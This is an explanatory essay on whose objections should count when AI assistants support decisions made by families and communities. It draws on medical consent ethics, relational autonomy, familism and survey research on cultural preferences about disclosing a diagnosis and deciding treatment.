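# Whose objections count when AI serves decisions made by families and communities

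## What changes when the decision-maker is a group?

Families and communities make many decisions together, such as how to care for a dying parent, whether to sell land, or what a local clinic may do with patients' records. Some now bring artificial intelligence (AI) into the discussion. They often use an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on text that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. The assistant may summarise a doctor's letters, compare the options or recommend one.

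Most AI assistants that support decisions, and most rules for overseeing them, are designed for a single person who asks the question, makes the decision, lives with the result and complains if it goes wrong. In a family or village, these may be four different people. It is then unclear whose complaint should count, and whether it should get a reply, delay the decision or stop it.

Ethicists have argued about consent in families and communities for decades, but research on AI assistants that come to involve more than one person is much newer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, searched for work published between January 2022 and September 2026 and included 58 studies, 53 of them from 2025 or 2026. Of the 118 instances of risk they drew from these studies, seven arose in health care and six in households, compared with 31 in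 companies and other organisations. Guidance on how an assistant should behave at a patient's bedside therefore has to draw heavily on medical and research ethics.

### Two invented cases

A 78-year-old woman has advanced cancer. Her oncologist offers four care plans: a full course of chemotherapy, a reduced-dose course, palliative care at home (relief of pain and other symptoms, without trying to shrink the tumour), and a place in a hospice. She discusses them with her husband and their three adult children, a daughter and two sons. The elder son has an AI adviser on his phone. He uploads her letters and scan reports, types the questions, and reads out the answers, or the parts he thinks she should hear. She is lucid on most days but tires early, and she has never written to the adviser herself.

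In the other case, a rural district must decide whether its only clinic may use an AI triage tool, a program that ranks arriving patients by urgency. A company would build the tool from residents' health records, and the clinic's nurses would operate it. The elected council that runs the clinic will vote on the decision. The tool would rank every patient, including seasonal farm workers who have no vote in the district.

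### Four roles

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash fills four roles at once. They instruct the AI, have the authority to decide what to do, bear the consequences, and may object to the advice or to the AI being involved at all. In the two invented cases, different people fill these roles.

| Role | Lone user | The family | The district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructs the AI | The user | The eldest son | The company and the nurses |
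| Has authority to decide | The user | The mother, while she is capable of deciding | The elected council |
| Bears the consequences | The user | The mother above all, then her husband and children | Patients whom the tool ranks, and people whose records went into it |
| May object | The user | The mother; the others' claim is open to dispute | Open to dispute |

People often ask AI about someone else's illness. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot from January 2026. Among those about symptoms or existing conditions, one in seven concerned somebody else, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. According to *Health Check*, Microsoft AI's summary of the research, people asking for others more often want help summarising a medical history, comparing treatments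 or translating clinical language, and the eldest son wants much the same help.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between 46% and 64% of the conversations, depending on the country, concerned the user's own health. The rest include conversations whose subject was unclear, so they do not measure how often people ask for others. Questions about dependents made up 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria and 1% of men's; the figures were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, 6% and 1% in Brazil, and 3% for both in India. The researchers recruited paid donors through a crowdsourcing platform, so these percentages are a rough guide at best. They also do not show whether the parent or partner a user asked about knew of the conversation.

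The split matters for safety. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored the answers using what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. They recommend safety checks that use the information the system already has about its user. Such a check might do little for the woman with cancer, because the history on the phone is mostly her son's.

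Computer scientists have borrowed the term "principal" from economics, where it means the person on whose behalf an agent acts. An AI system's principal is a person whose instructions or interests its makers have set it up to serve. This definition is hard to apply here because the son gives the instructions, but the interests at stake are mainly his mother's. Chen and colleagues reserve the term for users. By their definitions, the mother is a "non-user", someone who does not operate the assistant but whom it affects through its outputs or through information about her.

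The people who decide can also differ from the people who bear the consequences. The mother is the affected member of the family because she bears the main consequences of the choice, but if she comes home to die, her husband will be up with her at night and her daughter may have to cut her working hours. In the district, the council votes, and a patient whom the tool ranks too low has to wait.

Who may object is the least settled of the four. A person with standing is entitled to have an objection considered and answered, but the other roles don't determine who has standing. The husband neither operates the adviser nor has authority over his wife's treatment, yet it would be odd to treat him as an outsider.

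### The individual as the default

Medicine has a well-developed procedure, informed consent, for decisions that belong to one person. A patient voluntarily agrees to a treatment, or a volunteer agrees to take part in research, on the basis of adequate information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the checklist that many health professionals have in mind: the person has the capacity to decide, receives all the relevant information, understands it, and voluntarily chooses to accept or refuse.

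To have capacity, a patient must be able to communicate a choice, understand the facts, appreciate that they apply to her own life, and reason with them, for instance by weighing risks against benefits. Appreciation is the least obvious of these abilities, and the encyclopedia gives the example of a confused elderly woman who lacks it. She can repeat her surgeons' warning that she may die unless they amputate her gangrenous feet, but she then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

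Clinicians judge capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. A patient may be able to choose between home and hospice in the morning but unable to weigh up two doses of chemotherapy that evening. For each decision, the verdict has to be yes or no, because somebody must have the final word. If the patient has capacity, others must honour her choice even if they disagree with it, and her disagreement with the doctor is not evidence that she lacks capacity. If she does lack it, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for her, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that her present wishes still matter. The woman of 78 therefore chooses the plan for as long as she has capacity, whatever the adviser recommends and however the children would vote. If she loses capacity, the authority passes to someone else at the table, possibly the son holding the phone.

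The checklist is based on a particular view of the person. A US national commission stated that view in April 1979, in the principles for research on human subjects that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission wrote that respect for persons requires researchers to treat individuals as autonomous agents and to protect those with diminished autonomy. It described an autonomous person as an individual who can deliberate about personal goals and act accordingly.

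There were good reasons for this. The commission had in mind the experiments on concentration camp prisoners and other abuses of research subjects. Igel and Lerner (2016), in *Moving Past Individual and "Pure" Autonomy*, describe a similar change in medical care, where from the 1970s the patient's right to self-determination displaced the doctor's authority, partly in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Shared decision-making, which became prominent in the 1990s, treats doctor and patient as partners but still gives the patient the primary role.

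Research ethicists were late to consider communities. Weijer (2000), in *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, observed that ethicists had concentrated for 50 years on individual subjects and vulnerable groups, and Dickert and Sugarman (2005), in *Ethical goals of community consultation in research*, still called the emphasis on individuals traditional. Philosophers have also questioned this emphasis, notably those who defend relational autonomy, the view that people govern themselves through their relationships rather than in isolation.

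Engineers reached a similar default in a different way. Chen and colleagues call it the single-user assumption, meaning that designers organise an assistant's information and authority around one primary user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace it to how developers train models. Training conversations usually have a single slot for an end user, so if a mother and son both speak, their words go in the same slot, at best with a name in front. At a later stage, developers typically reduce people's preferences between answers to a single score, which the model learns to raise, and neither step provides for two people who want different things.

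This becomes a problem for value elicitation, which means finding out what people care about so that an AI system can act on it. With a lone user there is one set of values to find out. For a group, Yang and colleagues describe the assistant's task as choosing, among the actions that the rules permit, the action *a* with the highest value of

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Here U₁(a) measures how well the action serves the first person, and w₁ is the priority that somebody outside the system has assigned to that person. The other terms work the same way. Suppose the mother rates palliative care at home at 10 and full chemotherapy at 2, while her eldest son rates them at 4 and 9. If the two count equally, home care wins by 14 to 11. If the son counts double, perhaps only because he is the one typing, chemotherapy wins by 20 to 18, although nobody's values have changed. Better questions might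 reveal the ratings but not the weights, because the weights express a judgement about whose wishes should prevail. Yang and colleagues built fixed ratings and weights into their own tests and did not try to elicit either.

### What an objection can do

An objection is a person's or body's stated opposition to a decision or to the AI's part in it. The daughter might think full chemotherapy is a mistake, or she might accept it but object that the family is relying on a chatbot only her brother has consulted. Either way, her objection can have any of five effects, which vary greatly in strength.

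The weakest way for the daughter's objection to count is that somebody has to answer it. US rules give communities roughly this much in emergency research where researchers cannot practicably obtain individual consent. Researchers must consult the community and ought to consider its input, but they need not comply with it, as Steel (2026) points out in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* A reply can be perfunctory, but it may still be what the daughter most wants, especially if it includes the questions her brother typed.

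An objection may also delay the decision, say for a week while the oncologist reviews the adviser's comparison of the plans. Delay often isn't neutral, even when it looks that way. If the district puts off its triage tool for a year, it loses at most the good the tool would have done in that year. But the woman with cancer may not have a year, and postponing chemotherapy for long enough has the same effect as refusing it.

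A veto is the power to stop a decision by objecting. Competent adults have a veto over their own enrolment in a trial, so researchers may not enrol a person who refuses, even if the trial then cannot go ahead. Giving a veto to everyone whom a decision affects cannot work as a general rule, as an example from Steel shows. Driving out of one's home very slightly raises the risk of death for pedestrians, and staying in very slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour both veto what endangers them, the driver has no permissible option but must still either go or stay. The family is in much the same position, because leaving the cancer untreated is also an option that a relative could veto. In terms of the formula, a veto rules out an action however high its total, and five relatives with a veto each can easily rule out every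 plan on a list of four.

An appeal sends the decision to someone who did not make it, such as a hospital ethics committee, a court or a regulator. Appeal is one form of contestation, which means challenging a decision through a procedure that obliges someone to answer and allows the decision to change. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision", and note that challenges can also uncover systemic errors, which helps people who never complained. Here too the default challenger is an individual. Landau and colleagues deal with government decisions about individuals, and Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right modelled on due process, the fair procedure that a state owes people whose rights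 or interests it is about to affect. The model suits a loan applicant turned down by a bank's software, but it suits the district less well because the council's vote on the triage tool is not a decision about any one resident.

Lastly, an objection may let the objector leave. Participants can withdraw from a trial without penalty, and the district could allow residents to keep their records out of the tool. How much this protects them depends on whether they can also avoid the decision's effects. A resident who withdraws her records will still encounter the tool when she arrives at the only clinic. The younger son can leave the family discussion, but leaving won't change his mother's treatment.

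A person with standing to object is entitled only to an answer. One can therefore believe that the husband must get a reply, and even a few days' delay, without believing that he can stop his wife from choosing the hospice.

### Three kinds of group

How an objection works also depends on whether anyone can raise it on the group's behalf. A family usually has no formal procedure for this. Its members know one another well, and authority among them rests on habit, affection, age and sometimes money. An oncologist can see little of this, let alone the developer of an AI adviser. If the eldest son tells the AI that the family has decided, it has no record to check his claim against.

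In a community with a recognised authority, such as the rural district, a council, an assembly or a body of elders can take a position for its members. Outsiders know whom to approach, though they may still disagree with the authority about what effect its opposition should have. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, whose research guidelines Steel quotes, advises the parties to specify in advance who will have the final say, and does not favour either side.

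Other people, such as the district's residents with diabetes or the seasonal farm workers, share a trait or a place but have no body that speaks for them. If the triage tool underrates the urgency of diabetic patients, it may do so for all of them, yet each can object only as one patient. Some definitions still count such people as a community. One from the US National Institutes of Health, which Steel also quotes, covers people linked by "geographic proximity, special interest, or similar situations". Weijer proposed classifying communities by their characteristics and fitting the protections to the type, which at least avoids requiring a council's permission where no council exists.

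A single decision may involve more than one kind of group. The council can vote on the triage tool on behalf of the district, but it is much less clear that the council can do so on behalf of the diabetic residents, who may be a small minority of its voters, or the farm workers, who cannot vote in council elections.

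## Does respecting autonomy mean that each person decides alone?

As long as the woman with cancer has capacity, the choice among the four care plans is hers, but she may not want to make it alone. She might want to hear her husband's view before forming her own, or prefer that her children talk to the oncologist and tell her what they have decided. Whether doctors can follow either preference and still respect her autonomy depends on what autonomy is.

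### The standard account

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), people generally understand autonomy as the capacity to live by one's own reasons and motives, free of manipulative or distorting outside forces. In medical ethics, the most influential version comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics* (Gómez-Vírseda, de Maeseneer and Gastmans, 2020) explains that they require a patient to act intentionally, understand what she is doing, and be free of interference. Informed consent puts these conditions into practice.

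Requiring each person's own consent is easy to apply, because it settles who decides without anyone having to judge whether the decision is wise. It also allows other people to be involved. Dove, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond individualism*, point to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research. The declaration allows researchers to consult relatives or community leaders where appropriate, in addition to obtaining the participant's own consent.

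Read strictly, then, the standard account requires only that nobody else make the patient's decision. Its critics object to what happens when staff treat non-interference as all that respect requires, and so give the patient the facts, keep her family at a distance and leave her to decide alone. According to one view that Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues cite, some doctors even use the patient's autonomy as an excuse for not giving guidance when she or her family asks for it.

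### What relationships contribute

The main alternative took shape in Mackenzie and Stoljar's collection of feminist essays, *Relational autonomy* (2000). They describe relational accounts as sharing the conviction "that persons are socially embedded" and that their identities form within relationships, under the influence of race, class, gender and ethnicity (quoted in Baumann, *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, 2008). Baumann observes that the label is no longer very informative because so many philosophers now accept this. They still disagree about how relationships matter.

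On a causal account, relationships help people become and remain autonomous, but whether someone is autonomous at a given moment depends on her own psychology. In John Christman's theory, as Baumann sets it out, a person is autonomous with respect to a motive if she is competent and would not feel alienated from the motive if she reflected on how she came to have it. Hanna and Peter, for instance, both have a strong urge to compete and may have had the same upbringing. When Peter thinks about where the urge came from, he wants to be rid of it, and Hanna does not, so only Hanna is autonomous in this respect. Christman adds that the reflection doesn't count if the person's circumstances have disabled her ability to reflect, for example by denying her all education.

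On a constitutive account, social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person must have an adequate range of options and must actually be able to manage the key aspects of her life even if others try to coerce her. On her view, a person can be content with her life without being autonomous, because she may not meet these conditions.

Suppose the 78-year-old woman has always left large decisions to her husband and is glad to. Christman would ask how she would feel about this habit if she considered its history. Oshana would ask whether she could overrule him if she tried. A doctor might be able to answer Christman's question by talking to her for an hour, but to answer Oshana's, the doctor would need to know something about the marriage, and probably who controls the money.

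Philosophers also disagree about whether there are limits to what a person can autonomously choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* calls a theory procedural if any preference can count as autonomous, provided that the person has reflected on it critically or is able to. Strong substantive theories restrict the content of autonomous preferences, so that nobody can autonomously prefer to be subservient. Weak substantive theories don't restrict the content but require certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect.

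The usual test case is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who moves to a new city for her husband's job, tends not to form interests of her own, and, when she does, counts them as less important than his. A procedural theorist may have to call her autonomous if she wholeheartedly endorses this life, but a strong substantive theorist cannot. On a weak substantive theory, her autonomy depends on whether she thinks her own judgement is worth anything. This dispute is separate from the one between Christman and Oshana, because one could hold that relationships merely help autonomy to develop and still deny that anyone can autonomously choose servitude.

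In *Scaffolding informed consent*, Wilkinson and Levy (2024) go further than most relational theorists by arguing that other people do some of our thinking for us, as when one partner in a couple remembers the birthdays and the other the bills. Values work in a similar way. Someone may be sincerely committed to equality but rely on people she trusts to work out what it requires. The woman with cancer may know that she wants to keep her dignity, yet need her daughter's help to see whether a hospice or her own bedroom would serve it better. If the hospital keeps the daughter out, it may prevent the mother from expressing her own values. Wilkinson and Levy conclude that such decisions need protection from undesired influence rather than from all influence, which leaves the patient to choose whom she relies on.

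### Involving others without asking for their consent

Dove and colleagues used four case studies to ask what relational autonomy would change in practice. In one, a woman they call Eva, who has several chronic conditions and often works in places without internet access, gave her sister the password to her medical records so that she could reorder a prescription. Eva felt guilty because the system was designed for a single user. In December 2015 Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners issued guidance on formal proxy access. Patients can now choose what a relative may do in their records, monitor the relative's use and withdraw permission, and a doctor who suspects coercion can refuse access. A similar permission would let the woman with cancer decide which of her letters her son may upload to his adviser.

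In another case, researchers asked pregnant women for samples of the placenta and cord blood. One woman was willing to take part but wanted to ask her husband before signing for what she called "the baby bit", because it was his baby too. Dove and colleagues considered requiring the partner's consent but rejected the idea, because it might let a partner stop a woman from taking part, and because some women have no partner or do not wish to name him. They would instead require only the woman's signature, ask her whom she would like to consult, and give her time to do so.

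When researchers learn more about a gene, genetics clinics must decide whether to contact former patients. Dove and colleagues favour agreeing at the outset that the clinic will keep and interpret the data, and that the patient will prompt a review by staying in touch.

John Smith's case is harder. He has a gene mutation that causes early heart disease. Two years after his test, a relative, Jeff, comes to the same clinic, which has no record that John agreed to share anything. Dove and colleagues suggest treating the existence of the mutation as the family's information, and John's own diagnosis as confidential to him. They think it would be unfair to give John a veto over the family's information. Relatives gain something they would not get under a purely individual account of autonomy, but the argument for it rests on benefit to the family, fairness and reciprocity, since clinicians used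 information about the relatives' health to decide whether John could have the test. Jeff also learns about his own risk without gaining any say in John's treatment.

Dove and colleagues conclude from the four cases that relatives and community elders may be involved in a decision, but that their consent should not be required. Requiring it would undermine the final say of the person most affected, rely on assumptions about who is important to her, and expose her to any inequalities of power among them. Dove and colleagues allow legal exceptions, such as those for public health. Otherwise, they hold that others may persuade a patient to consult her family but may not force her to.

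Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues reach a similar position on end-of-life decisions, where the patient's wishes are often less steady. They describe a fictional Belgian patient, Mr Philip, who is 45 and dying of liver disease. He asks his doctor for euthanasia, suspends the request after a long talk with a priest, and renews it after a haemorrhage and a quarrel with his sister. The decision his doctor recorded would therefore depend on when the doctor asked. Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and as something a person exercises over time and with feelings and a body as well as reason. They replace the doctor-patient pair with a triad that includes the family. The priest and the sister are legitimate advisers as long as Mr Philip asks for their advice and remains independent enough to reject it.

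In their procedure, the care team first drafts a plan based on his best interests and what it has learned of his goals. If his decision fits the plan, the team can honour it. If not, the team reassesses his autonomy, including the role of his relationships, and lets some time pass. If the decision then proves authentic and stable, it stands, even if it conflicts with the clinicians' view of his interests. Otherwise the team suspends the euthanasia and keeps talking.

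This gives the sister a voice and the clinicians the power to delay. That power needs watching because any departure from the team's plan triggers a reassessment. Waiting is prudent before an irreversible act such as euthanasia, but it would be harder to justify if the woman with cancer refused chemotherapy and the team kept reassessing her until she changed her mind.

### The patient who would rather not decide

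Dove and colleagues mostly discuss patients who want help with a decision. Others want to hand the decision over, and Gilbar and Miola (2015) argue in *One Size Fits All?* that English law serves these patients badly. Their main example is the 1992 case *Re T*, in which a woman who had once been a Jehovah's Witness refused blood transfusions after talking alone with her mother, a practising member of the faith. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Donaldson accepted that relatives may persuade a patient, however strongly, as long as they do not overbear the independence of her decision. The court still found undue influence, although the mother gave no evidence and nobody knew what she had said. Gilbar and Miola think the judges relied mainly on the mother's beliefs and her relationship with her daughter. They also cite the suspicion that nobody would have questioned the mother's influence if she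 had persuaded her daughter to accept blood.

The suspicion is probably right, but the asymmetry has some justification. The daughter was in pain and on medication, and refusing blood can be fatal. Still, if closeness counts as evidence of pressure, a patient may invalidate her choice by taking advice from the people she most wants beside her.

Gilbar and Miola also criticized the English rule on disclosure, which then required doctors to tell patients whatever a reasonable patient in the same position would want to know. That standard is a poor fit for a patient who would rather her daughter heard the prognosis first. They proposed fitting disclosure to the particular patient, as Australian courts had done since 1992. Soon afterwards, the UK Supreme Court, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), extended the duty to risks that the doctor should know the particular patient would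 care about. Dove and colleagues note that the ruling still ties consent to the individual patient and her ability to decide, so it does little for someone who wants a relative to receive the news.

Gilbar and Miola think such a patient must still decide one thing herself, which is whether to make the treatment decision or pass that authority to a relative. She must do so after reflecting on her own wishes and her culture's values, and free of undue pressure. She needn't know much to make this choice. The legal scholar Alasdair Maclean, whom they discuss, thinks a patient may decline all information except the fact that she needs an operation or other treatment. But the request to keep bad news from her has to come from her, not her family. A son may end up making the whole treatment decision, on authority that his mother has given him and presumably can take back. Gilbar and Miola admit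 that this arrangement may not suit families in which nobody thinks the authority was hers to give.

### When the family or the community comes first

Familism, the view that the family as a unit has authority over important decisions about its members, starts from such families. Ruiping Fan's 1997 article gives a Confucian version, contrasting self-determination with "family-determination". In Gilbar and Miola's summary, the East Asian approach gives the family authority over medical decisions because a person's life is inseparable from her family's, and because care and harmonious dependence are goods. They quote Farhat Moazam making a similar point about Pakistan: "you are your family and your family is you".

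The argument has force in serious illness because the relatives will nurse the patient, pay for her care and mourn her. *Some Unresolved Ethical Challenges in Healthcare Decision-Making* (Menon, Entwistle and colleagues, 2020) reports that Singapore's law requires adult children to fund the basic needs, including medical costs, of parents aged 60 or over who cannot provide for themselves. It is awkward to impose such duties on people and then tell them they have no say in the decision. A familist can add that a frightened and exhausted patient may be better off if those who love her carry the burden of choosing. A familist can also argue that a hospital that insists on her signature isn't neutral, since it imposes one idea of the person on a family that holds another.

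Familism gives the decision to the family as a whole. The patient keeps a voice within the family, but her refusal no longer settles the matter. Familism does not give each relative a veto. If the family settles on full chemotherapy, the daughter who opposes it is overruled along with her mother. The principle also does not determine who speaks for the family. According to Gilbar and Miola, in many South Asian, Middle Eastern and North African families the husband, father or eldest son would do so, with input from the others.

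The weak point of the familist view is the claim that patient and family are one. This is most plausible when they agree, but then it hardly matters who has authority. If the mother wants hospice care and her sons want her to have chemotherapy, the familist has to explain why her wishes should yield to theirs when she is the one who will undergo the treatment. The sons' duties towards her are a reason to hear them, but a weaker reason to let them decide, because she bears more of the consequences than anyone.

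African communal accounts of the person begin from a similar premise. Ubuntu is the idea that people become persons through their relationships with others. *A critique of the principle of 'respect for autonomy'* (Behrens, 2018) uses African thought to argue that this principle, the dominant one in bioethics, is too individualistic. Behrens writes that on many African accounts people should make decisions about their bodies and lives "in engagement with their families and communities" (quoted in BioEdge's *More Ubuntu, less autonomy, says South African bioethicist*). Behrens also thinks that people from individualist societies will recognise this if they are honest, since they too want their loved ones' support and worry about how their choices affect those loved ones.

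Behrens would replace respect for autonomy with respect for persons. The Belmont commission used the same phrase, but Behrens draws on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz to define a person by relationships. People with agency have a right to self-determination, and people without agency are owed protection. This gives relatives a strong voice. Patients owe it to their relatives to consult them, whereas for Dove and colleagues, staff encourage such consultation. The patient still makes the decision, and relatives cannot veto it.

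Other writers in this tradition also protect the individual. In *A relational theory of dignity and human rights*, Metz (2024) grounds human rights in people's capacity for harmonious or friendly relationships, and thinks that even a right to bodily integrity can rest on it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) applies Behrens's principle to AI. It describes African communitarianism as joining communal solidarity to individual dignity, and calls for the law to protect each person's informed consent to the use of data. A stronger communal view, on which the community's decision overrides the individual's, would need more support than the claim that we become persons through others. Behrens and Metz accept that claim without drawing the stronger conclusion.

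### What it would take to justify a family veto

Similarly, relational autonomy doesn't imply a family veto. Even if the mother could never have learned to think for herself without her husband and children, it doesn't follow that they may stop her from acting on what she thinks, any more than the teacher who taught her to read may choose her books. A veto is harder to defend on a constitutive account such as Oshana's, which holds that autonomy partly consists in having real power over one's own life. On that account, a son who can block his mother's choice makes her less autonomous. Menon and colleagues likewise argue that relational accounts can justify a family's help as long as authority stays primarily with the patient.

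A veto therefore needs a further premise, and the philosopher John Hardwig might supply one. In a passage that Gilbar and Miola quote, he argues that the interests of patients and relatives are "morally to be weighed equally". If treatment would ruin a relative's life, the relative's interests might even prevail. But weighing interests equally doesn't give relatives a veto. When the mother's and her son's ratings of the care plans counted equally, home care still won, and the son could not have stopped it. Hardwig is also describing how a patient ought to choose, and she may have a duty to consider her husband's exhaustion even if he has no power to enforce it. Hilde and James Lindemann Nelson also want patients to consider their families, but they think that relatives' interests cannot override the patient's wishes, because she has the most at stake.

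Familism instead holds that authority belongs to the family from the start. That would justify letting the family decide, but it would give each member a veto only if the family's own rule were unanimity. The patient could also grant a veto herself by saying that she will not go ahead unless her husband agrees. This kind of veto is the easiest to defend, though it may be unclear whether she meant it or gave in to pressure.

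Relatives have something like a veto over their own contributions. If a husband says that he cannot nurse his wife at home, palliative care there may be impossible without paid help. He is entitled to withhold his own labour, and she still chooses among the remaining plans. Some family objections that look like claims to control a patient's treatment may be of this kind, so a doctor or an AI adviser would do well to ask whether a relative is objecting to the treatment or declining to help provide it.

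### Can a machine be one of the relationships?

If other people can support someone's autonomy without taking over her decisions, perhaps software can too. In *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024) think it can, within limits. They model a choice as a table. Each row is an available action, each column is a possible state of the world, and each cell contains a number for how much the chooser values that outcome. In their example, someone who thinks she has a 20% chance of falling ill is deciding whether to buy health insurance.

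| | Falls ill (20%) | Stays well (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8 |

An option's expected value is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its probability. It is highest for no insurance, so she should go without. But people are bad at judging small risks and tend to discount the future. If a doctor or a program persuaded her, on good evidence, that her chance of falling ill was 60%, premium insurance would have the highest expected value, at 4.8, compared with 4.4 for basic and 4 for none. The adviser would have changed her decision without changing her values. Kempt and colleagues count such help as support for autonomy, as long as the adviser doesn't remove options or use incentives to alter what the outcomes are worth to her.

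Kempt and colleagues also think a machine can help where human relationships fail. They imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion but is afraid to tell her family or most of her friends. A chatbot could give her information, help her plan her finances and let her think about what she wants. The argument rests on an invented case, and Kempt and colleagues are openly optimistic about designers' ability to correct the biases of such systems.

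They do not treat the chatbot as a substitute for a friend. They say it matches her words to patterns in its data without judging her character, it has no interests of its own, and nobody can sensibly blame it for a mistake. They conclude that machines can support the relationships that make people autonomous but should not replace them.

Kempt and colleagues assume that the person filling in the table is the one whose decision it is. The adviser in the cancer family does not meet that condition, because the numbers should be the mother's and so far her son has supplied them all. The adviser may well be correcting his estimates of the risks and helping him think more clearly about what he wants for her. That would support his autonomy, but it would support hers only if he brought her into the conversation.

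## Who decides when a family decides about treatment?

The woman with cancer might ask her children to decide about her treatment, or they might assume that the decision is the family's. In either case, an observer might see her son talking to the oncologist while she waits in her room. Researchers have tried to find out how many patients want their families to decide, and what happens to those who don't.

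### Four groups in Los Angeles

*Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers from the respondent's own group described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should say that it would probably be fatal, and who should mainly decide about machines that could prolong the patient's life for a little while. The last column below comes from *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (Frank, Blackhall and colleagues, 1998), a follow-up by the same team.

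| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient the cancer will probably be fatal | Patient should decide on life support | Family should decide on life support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% | 21% |
| African American | 89% | 63% | 60% | 26% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% | 46% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% | 57% |

In every group, at least 90% thought the doctor should tell the family. They disagreed about whether the patient should hear the news as well.

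The differences between the groups are large, but they are a poor guide to any one patient's views. A doctor who assumed that everyone shared their group's majority view on life support would have been wrong about 43% of the Korean Americans and 35% of the European Americans. The Mexican Americans had no majority view. Age mattered too, with 25% of Korean Americans over 80 wanting the patient to know the diagnosis, compared with 52% of younger Korean Americans.

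Support for telling patients their diagnosis did not always come with support for letting them decide about treatment. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely to favour telling the patient the diagnosis (83%, compared with 60% of other Mexican Americans), but they were no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support.

Attitudes toward telling patients their diagnosis also change over time. Blackhall and colleagues point out that a 1961 survey found that 90% of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer, but by 1979, 97% made it their policy to tell them. They advised asking each patient whether she wants to receive the information and make the decision herself, or would rather her family handled both.

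### Differences within countries

Later surveys support that advice. Alden and colleagues (2018), in *Who Decides*, presented six medical scenarios to about 290 middle-aged city dwellers in each of seven countries: Australia, China, India, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and the United States. In all seven, people who wanted more say for themselves wanted less family involvement, and in five, people who placed more value on their ties to others wanted more family involvement.

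*Family involvement in medical decision making in Europe and the United States* (2022) repeated the study with 2,750 people in Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and the main patterns held. Wishes varied widely within each culture. Neither study shows that all countries have the same average. The first was an online survey of middle-aged people in cities, so it provides little evidence about the very old.

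*Desire for Information and Preference for Participation in Treatment Decisions* describes cancer patients at a hospital in India. About 66% wanted to share the decision about treatment with their family, 21% wanted to make it alone, and 13% wanted to leave it to their family.

Shamieh, Alarjeh and colleagues (2023) surveyed 200 patients in 2014 and 2015 for *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*. About 40% preferred a passive role, and most of these patients wanted the doctor to decide. Only 7.5% chose the family. The subtotals for doctor and family add up to more than the passive total, so the exact shares are uncertain. A 40-year-old man interviewed for *Culture sensitive care in oncology care settings in Jordan* sometimes preferred the doctor to tell him what to do, but at other times he wanted to take part, especially when the decision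 was serious.

Opinion in the Gulf is divided as well. Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, surveyed people in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, between 2019 and 2021. Of 203 respondents labelled as cancer patients, 51% disagreed that a doctor should withhold information at a relative's request, and 43% agreed. But 74 of the 203 were men and the cancers were gynaecological, so the group seems to combine patients with their relatives and can't show what the patients alone wanted.

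Among the doctors, 73% opposed withholding information at a relative's request, but only 7% thought a patient should be told about a poor prognosis. A patient may therefore stay uninformed even if no relative asked for this. *Clinical Applications of the History of Medicine in Muslim-Majority Nations* cites a 2019 survey of 200 doctors in Bahrain, more than 85% of whom would make exceptions to full disclosure, particularly if the family requested it.

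Some Western patients prefer not to know everything either. Alfahmi (2022), in *Patients' preference approach to overcome the moral implications of family-centred decisions*, cites British research in which 13% of patients wanted to hear only good news.

### What Mrs Kim wanted

Most of these surveys ask one question about treatment or one about authority. Frank and colleagues learned how much this can miss when they went back to some of the Korean Americans surveyed in Los Angeles. The group's survey answers had seemed contradictory. While 78% agreed that doctors should never stop life-sustaining machines because a miracle is always possible, only 14% wanted resuscitation for themselves if they were in a coma with no hope of recovery.

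A 79-year-old woman, whom Frank and colleagues call Mrs Kim, explained how she could hold both views. If she were dying, she would rather go sooner and without pain. But her children had a duty to try to keep her alive, and if they wanted to see her for even one more day, they might ask for the machines. She said she would be the one dying, "so I don't control the situation". At one point she agreed she would sign a document refusing such treatment, but she did not know what her children would do if she did. She was willing to discuss this because it was research and not real life.

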